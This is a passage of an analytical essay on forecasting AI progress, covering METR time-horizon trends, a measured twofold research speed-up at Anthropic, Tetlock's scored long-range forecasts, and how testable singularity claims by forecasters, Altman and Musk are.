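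The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the period. METR first reported a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are close to four months. At these rates, the horizon would multiply by about 3.3, 17 and 8 each year, respectively.

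*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, attributes the recent faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using so much of their computing for this method that they could no longer raise the share quickly.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will handle tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

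| Doubling time | Time needed | Arrival, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | Early 2027 |
| 4 months | About 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months | About 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The choice of period alone moves the date by more than a year. The same calculation can be tested against past measurements. In April 2025 METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon it later put at an hour. If the record had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 3.6 hours after thirteen months, less than a quarter of what METR measured at that point. Doubling every four months would have given 9.5 hours, and doubling every 89 days about 22.

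The starting point is also uncertain, because METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A test with few very long tasks can't distinguish a system that can just manage 16-hour tasks from one that can manage 40-hour tasks. The forecast therefore starts at the limit of what METR could reliably measure and extrapolates ten times further.

### How far to trust the lines

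Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for such errors, including those arising from people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it would shift the projected date of a working-month horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more capable people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

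Each doubling of the time horizon may not reflect an equal gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A system could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in the horizon may have required little improvement in ability. Outside that range, difficulty did rise fairly steadily, which gives some support to extending the line from 16 hours.

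METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejected an S-curve, because it saw no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. That sensitivity is a sensible reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

By November 2026 METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR had asked models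 to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI seems to handle shorter tasks in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI could complete at those companies were much shorter than the extrapolations implied. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks it could complete at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than extrapolated between June and October 2026. Naam attributes the gap to test design, because a program can mark only tasks with clear right answers, which are less common in ordinary work. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of acceleration.

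### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic has said it would take stronger precautions if AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point. Anthropic invited METR to check.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a less reassuring answer, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main figures. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own index of test results, the speed-up was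 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate had been climbing for weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, puts the September figure at 1.5 or more. The documentation for a later model gave 1.7, and including models Anthropic had not yet released raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at the released models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Outside forecasters normally see only released models, so their curves may not show an acceleration until months after it starts.

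METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and its best guess was that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. Most of that AI assisted people rather than working alone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

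Survey evidence can be misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, and the company as a whole had sped up only about twofold. One possible reason for the gap is that a programmer who finishes her code in an hour may still have to wait a week for the experiment that uses it.

If the figure of two is roughly right, Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in about a year. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress assumes that the rate doubles every ten years. The comparison is loose, because one company's test scores don't measure technology as a whole, but such a large change in slope counts against a single smooth curve. Vinge expected progress to speed up when superhuman minds took over research, but at Anthropic it seems to have sped up while people were still in charge.

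### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up whenever AI takes over research, after which progress may slow again if the feedback is too weak. People often call any such feedback recursive self-improvement (RSI), but Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a note for METR (2026) that others reserve the term for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that needs no human help. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or computing power.

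In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both triple every year, which makes this number 1.
2. The second is how much a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity.
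3. The third is how many points the index gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Past data suggest 6.5.

The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their productivity that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product just under 0.6, so the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it has been getting stronger.

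This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and Whitfill list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the first number to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the present 9% already exceeds. Other possible errors would mean the threshold is further off. Research effort may be growing faster than they assume, because companies now use so much computing to run AI researchers, and engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, as the polls at Anthropic suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". The model is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for judging whether the threshold is near.

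It also shows how an acceleration could begin and then stop. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and the slower parts then determine the pace. Some improvements are limited. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments need chips, and AI may lack the judgement to choose good experiments. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

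Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones, in which case a forecaster would see an explosion in the research curves but nothing unusual in Nordhaus's tests.

### What a curve can forecast

These curves are most reliable for predicting scores about a year ahead on tests like those already on the chart. After 2024, Epoch's line predicted such scores well. METR's gave the right direction and roughly the right amount of change, if the forecaster used recent data. At longer lead times, small differences in the doubling time compound. Over three years, a four-month doubling time produces more than 14 times as much growth as a seven-month one.

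Forecasts of social effects need separate evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. They could be badly wrong, but nobody can correct their forecast from METR's chart alone. A forecaster would also have to know which tasks firms will hand over to AI, how much checking the results will need, and what people will do with the time saved.

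Growth curves also give little warning of a change in the growth rate. Epoch's line steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and forecasters who simply extended the earlier data would have missed both changes. A slowdown could be just as abrupt if computing power became scarce or governments restricted research. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace shortly before METR published its assessment. If companies act on such calls, the line will bend for a reason that could not have been found in the earlier data.

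## Forecasting with a limit on foresight

Someone who says that the future is unknowable after a certain event, X, claims much more than someone who extends a trend line and expects it to bend eventually. She means that nobody's forecasts about the time after X are any better than ignorance. We should be able to check this claim against how well people do forecast, but in its usual form we can't.

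### Turning "unknowable" into a test

A person who calls the world after X unknowable gives no probability to any outcome, so nothing that happens can count against her. Even if that world turns out familiar, she can reply that nobody could have known it would. She also hasn't named a quantity to forecast, a standard of accuracy, or a sign by which people could agree that X has happened.

Precise forecasts are easier to judge, even decades later. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. It had about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was some 4% too high. But the organisation also warns that people may no longer measure a variable reliably by the time a forecast about it falls due. AI forecasters already have this problem, because METR's tasks have become too easy to measure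 the best systems.

A usable test of foresight needs four steps:

1. Choose quantities or events that people should still be able to measure later.
2. Collect probabilities for them at several lead times, such as one, five, ten and 25 years.
3. Choose a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "this will happen as often as it usually does".
4. Score the forecasters and the baseline, and find the lead time at which the forecasters stop doing better.

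The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. For a forecast of 90%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by giving a probability she doesn't believe.

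This procedure finds a prediction horizon, but a horizon alone is not evidence of a singularity, because most forecasts get worse with lead time. To show that X itself limits foresight, we would have to compare forecasts with the same lead time. It would be good evidence for Vinge's kind of limit if ten-year forecasts that ended before X easily beat their baseline, but ten-year forecasts on the same subjects that ran past X did not. Nobody could collect that evidence until some years after X.

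Kurzweil's rupture should be detectable earlier, because it comes on gradually. If accelerating change is eroding foresight, five-year forecasts made in the 2020s should beat their baseline by less than those made in the 1990s did. Testing this requires records of probability forecasts on similar questions over several decades, and few such records exist.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

One of the few comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of political experts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored answers that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022.

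Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would carry out at least one verifiable test explosion and openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject and the others were well-educated generalists.

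Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Their main baseline was demanding because it assigned every case a probability equal to how often the event actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and lead time | How often it happened | Brier score of the baseline | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
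| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts did very well on nuclear weapons. Their error at 25 years was still half the baseline's, and they had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the rest. They had no advantage over the baseline at five years, but there had been almost nothing to predict by then.

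Experts predicted border changes no better than generalists did. Both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25. Forecasts lose their advantage in this way as they approach a prediction horizon. The horizon is nearer for borders than for nuclear weapons because a border can move when a government falls, while a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can follow.

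Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to these scores and extended them. Just after 50 years, the border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50%, while the experts' nuclear forecasts would still be comfortably better after a century. But always saying 50% is a poor standard for rare events. If countries kept acquiring nuclear weapons at the same rate, about 22% of the candidates would do so within 50 years, and a forecaster who always said 22% would score 0.17. For borders, the choice of standard hardly matters, because the same calculation gives 40% and a score of 0.24.

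The study is small, and the good result on nuclear weapons depends on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each one and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say that they posed easy questions in a calm period. The results refute the idea that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but nothing like a singularity happened during the period they cover.

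In 1997, for example, the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, on average, and the others put it at 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If they had been used in that decade, the experts' average score over the ten- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else. Forecasters with a good record in ordinary times may therefore be too confident that nothing unusual will happen.

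Tetlock and colleagues prefer to score forecasts of disasters with a logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gives 1% to a catastrophe that then occurs, her Brier score is 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 she would get for saying 10%. Her logarithmic score is 4.6 instead of 2.3, which is twice as bad. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a singularity.

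### How far apart today's forecasts are

If AI has brought the prediction horizon close, current forecasts should show signs of it. The obvious sign is disagreement, and there is plenty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records). The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a far earlier date in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains what the group is forecasting.

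| | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Better than the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Other requirements | Commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | None stated |
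| Assumption | It happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | Median year 2050 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Some of this gap comes from wording. A company might use such a system privately for a while before selling it, or sell it at a high price. The panel also forecast the date on which most panellists would *agree* that such a system existed, and they may be slow to agree. Questions like this are easy to mishandle, and according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving a similar question.

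But the ability that the AI Futures Project describes is, if anything, the more demanding of the two, so it should arrive later. The panel's assumption also makes its date look earlier than it is. If 20% of the probability lies after 2100 or never, the date by which the thing is more likely than not to have happened is roughly 2057, not 2050. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them.)

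The assumption about a slowdown explains more of the gap, but not enough to close it. A quarter of the panel's conditional probability falls by 2039, which gives an overall chance of about 20% by then. That is consistent with an even chance before 2028 only if the panellists expect a deliberate slowdown to hold AI back for more than a decade. The survey also came half a year earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and some panellists have probably changed their minds since. Most of the gap still looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

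When forecasters say they are unsure or keep changing their minds, that can point to a horizon in a way that disagreement alone does not, because one side of a disagreement may be right. The middle half of the panel's conditional forecast covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large international group of experts, is vaguer even though it covers a shorter period. It considers it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or stall, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically. It gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list does little more than keep readers from being surprised.

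The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier. The group defines an "automated coder" as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, moved his median forecast for reaching this point from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

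*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks other named forecasters and finds that their expected dates for artificial general intelligence tended to move earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. The post links these shifts to which companies were prominent at the time. It also points out that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If everyone revises after each impressive or disappointing model, their dates may mostly reflect the latest release.

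Two surprises in 2026 give better evidence, because both concern short lead times. The institute's panel forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a new record of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's forecast almost exactly matches the old doubling time of seven months. The recent doubling time of four months implies more than six hours, so the panel apparently trusted the longer history over the recent trend. The panel misjudged a fairly predictable quantity, which doesn't show that the quantity has become unpredictable.

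The second surprise is harder to dismiss. In August the AI Futures Project ran its model with each forecaster's own estimates. Even with Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the factor was about 1.7. The measurement is very uncertain, and if the true factor is near the bottom of METR's range, the model was not so wrong. But if 1.7 is right, people who study this question full time did not foresee a change in the growth rate only a few months ahead, and every forecast date for superhuman AI depends on such changes.

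The panel also forecast how much AI will matter, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans, which is Vinge's own comparison. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* objects that long-range answers like these read more like opinion polls than forecasts. That is fair until somebody can score the answers, which for 2040 will be too late to learn much from them. The answers do show that most experts neither rule out Vinge's comparison nor expect it to come true by then.

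### Working close to the limit

Forecasters who suspect that an event limits their foresight can still forecast what would follow if it happened. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how society would change given several hypothetical events. The two organizations wanted to find out what people would conclude if AI began to automate its own development, since some expect an economic transformation and others doubt it.

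Splitting a forecast in this way can expose disagreements that the overall probability hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and would almost certainly build a bomb if it did (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The other thinks it will almost certainly survive but probably won't build one (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). They disagree about both steps, and could correct each other's mistakes if they compared their reasoning.

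Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition is met. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced that the group's dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They had been unclear about this, and some of them had already been assuming it. The change makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute. If 2027 passes without an automated coder, they can point to any pause or regulation and say that the condition was not met. To prevent this, they would need to say in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

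Another method is to write a detailed scenario and stop at a stated point. In 2021 Kokotajlo published one that ran to 2026. In a forum post introducing *AI 2027*, he says he had meant to continue the earlier scenario to artificial general intelligence and beyond but "chickened out".

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a dated story that continues through the creation of superhuman AI and has two endings. They call forecasting this "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but even further from past cases. They still think it worth attempting because armies learn from war games, and because concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right.

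AI Futures Project runs role-playing exercises that begin in April 2027 of its scenario. It explains that this is the last period in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because major governments will consider extreme moves after it. The supposed horizon is therefore partly political, since people's reactions to powerful AI become unpredictable before any superhuman mind has made an unpredictable choice.

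Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more often right, but specific ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. If a scenario contains ten claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of being true, so it makes more sense to score the claims separately.

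The group does this for its own scenario. In August it estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the section on early 2026, which was about automated coding, "very on-point". The group counts the section on mid-2026, in which China's government combined the country's AI projects and prioritized computing power, as more of a miss. Foresight may have failed somewhere between nine and fifteen months ahead, or politics may be harder to forecast than software at any lead time, but two sections are too few to tell. As with Kurzweil, it would be better if someone else graded the predictions.

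Physical or economic limits can also help forecasters where they can't predict choices. The group's model used to assume that AI researchers benefit immediately from each new discovery, but a company has to train a new model before it can use a better training method. Accounting for this delay made the fastest scenarios less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worried about similar delays that nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he required the step from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts to take at least six months. The figure is a guess, but his reasoning doesn't depend on knowing what the AI would decide to do.

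### Claims to have passed the horizon

Some people now say that we have already passed the horizon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The evidence that could refute this claim depends on what he meant by it.

He went on to predict in the same essay that 2026 would probably bring systems able to discover new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. These are ordinary forecasts with lead times of one and two years, and people can score them once they agree on what counts as a new insight. If he meant that the future had become unpredictable, these forecasts are evidence against that claim.

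Altman may have meant that there is no turning back, as for an astronaut who has crossed the horizon of a black hole. The astronaut might notice nothing as she crossed, which fits his remark that life still felt fairly normal. On this reading, a long halt in progress would show him wrong, for example if a treaty or a shortage of chips left the best systems of 2030 hardly better than those of 2025. But he gave no date by which to judge the claim.

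The word "takeoff" suggests a third meaning, that AI had begun to speed up its own progress. METR's assessment, which concerns the rival company Anthropic, gives Altman little support because he made his announcement during the slower period that METR used for comparison. Epoch's line had steepened earlier, in 2024, but then stayed straight, and a takeoff requires the rate to keep increasing.

Altman also wrote that exponential progress looks vertical when we look forward and flat when we look back, but is one smooth curve. An exponential curve, like Kurzweil's, has no special point that anyone could be past.

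In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity". This was false in Vinge's sense, because no machine then exceeded the best human minds across intellectual work. It was also nearly twenty years ahead of Kurzweil's date. Musk didn't define the term, so his claim can't be tested further.

The title of the AI Futures Project's November post says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 after all". This claim is bolder than Altman's or Musk's, and much better because it can be shown to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Outsiders can't observe that preference directly, but if a company still competed fiercely to hire human researchers in 2028,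 that would be good evidence that it didn't have this preference.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything is easier to score, because it comes with numbers. Someone who gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.12 if it does and 0.42 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives it 5% will get 0.90 or 0.0025. One result can't establish who is the better forecaster, but it would shift opinion a great deal, and it is due in little more than a year. They also call for companies to pause or slow down. If companies do, the forecast's condition fails and nobody will be able to score it.
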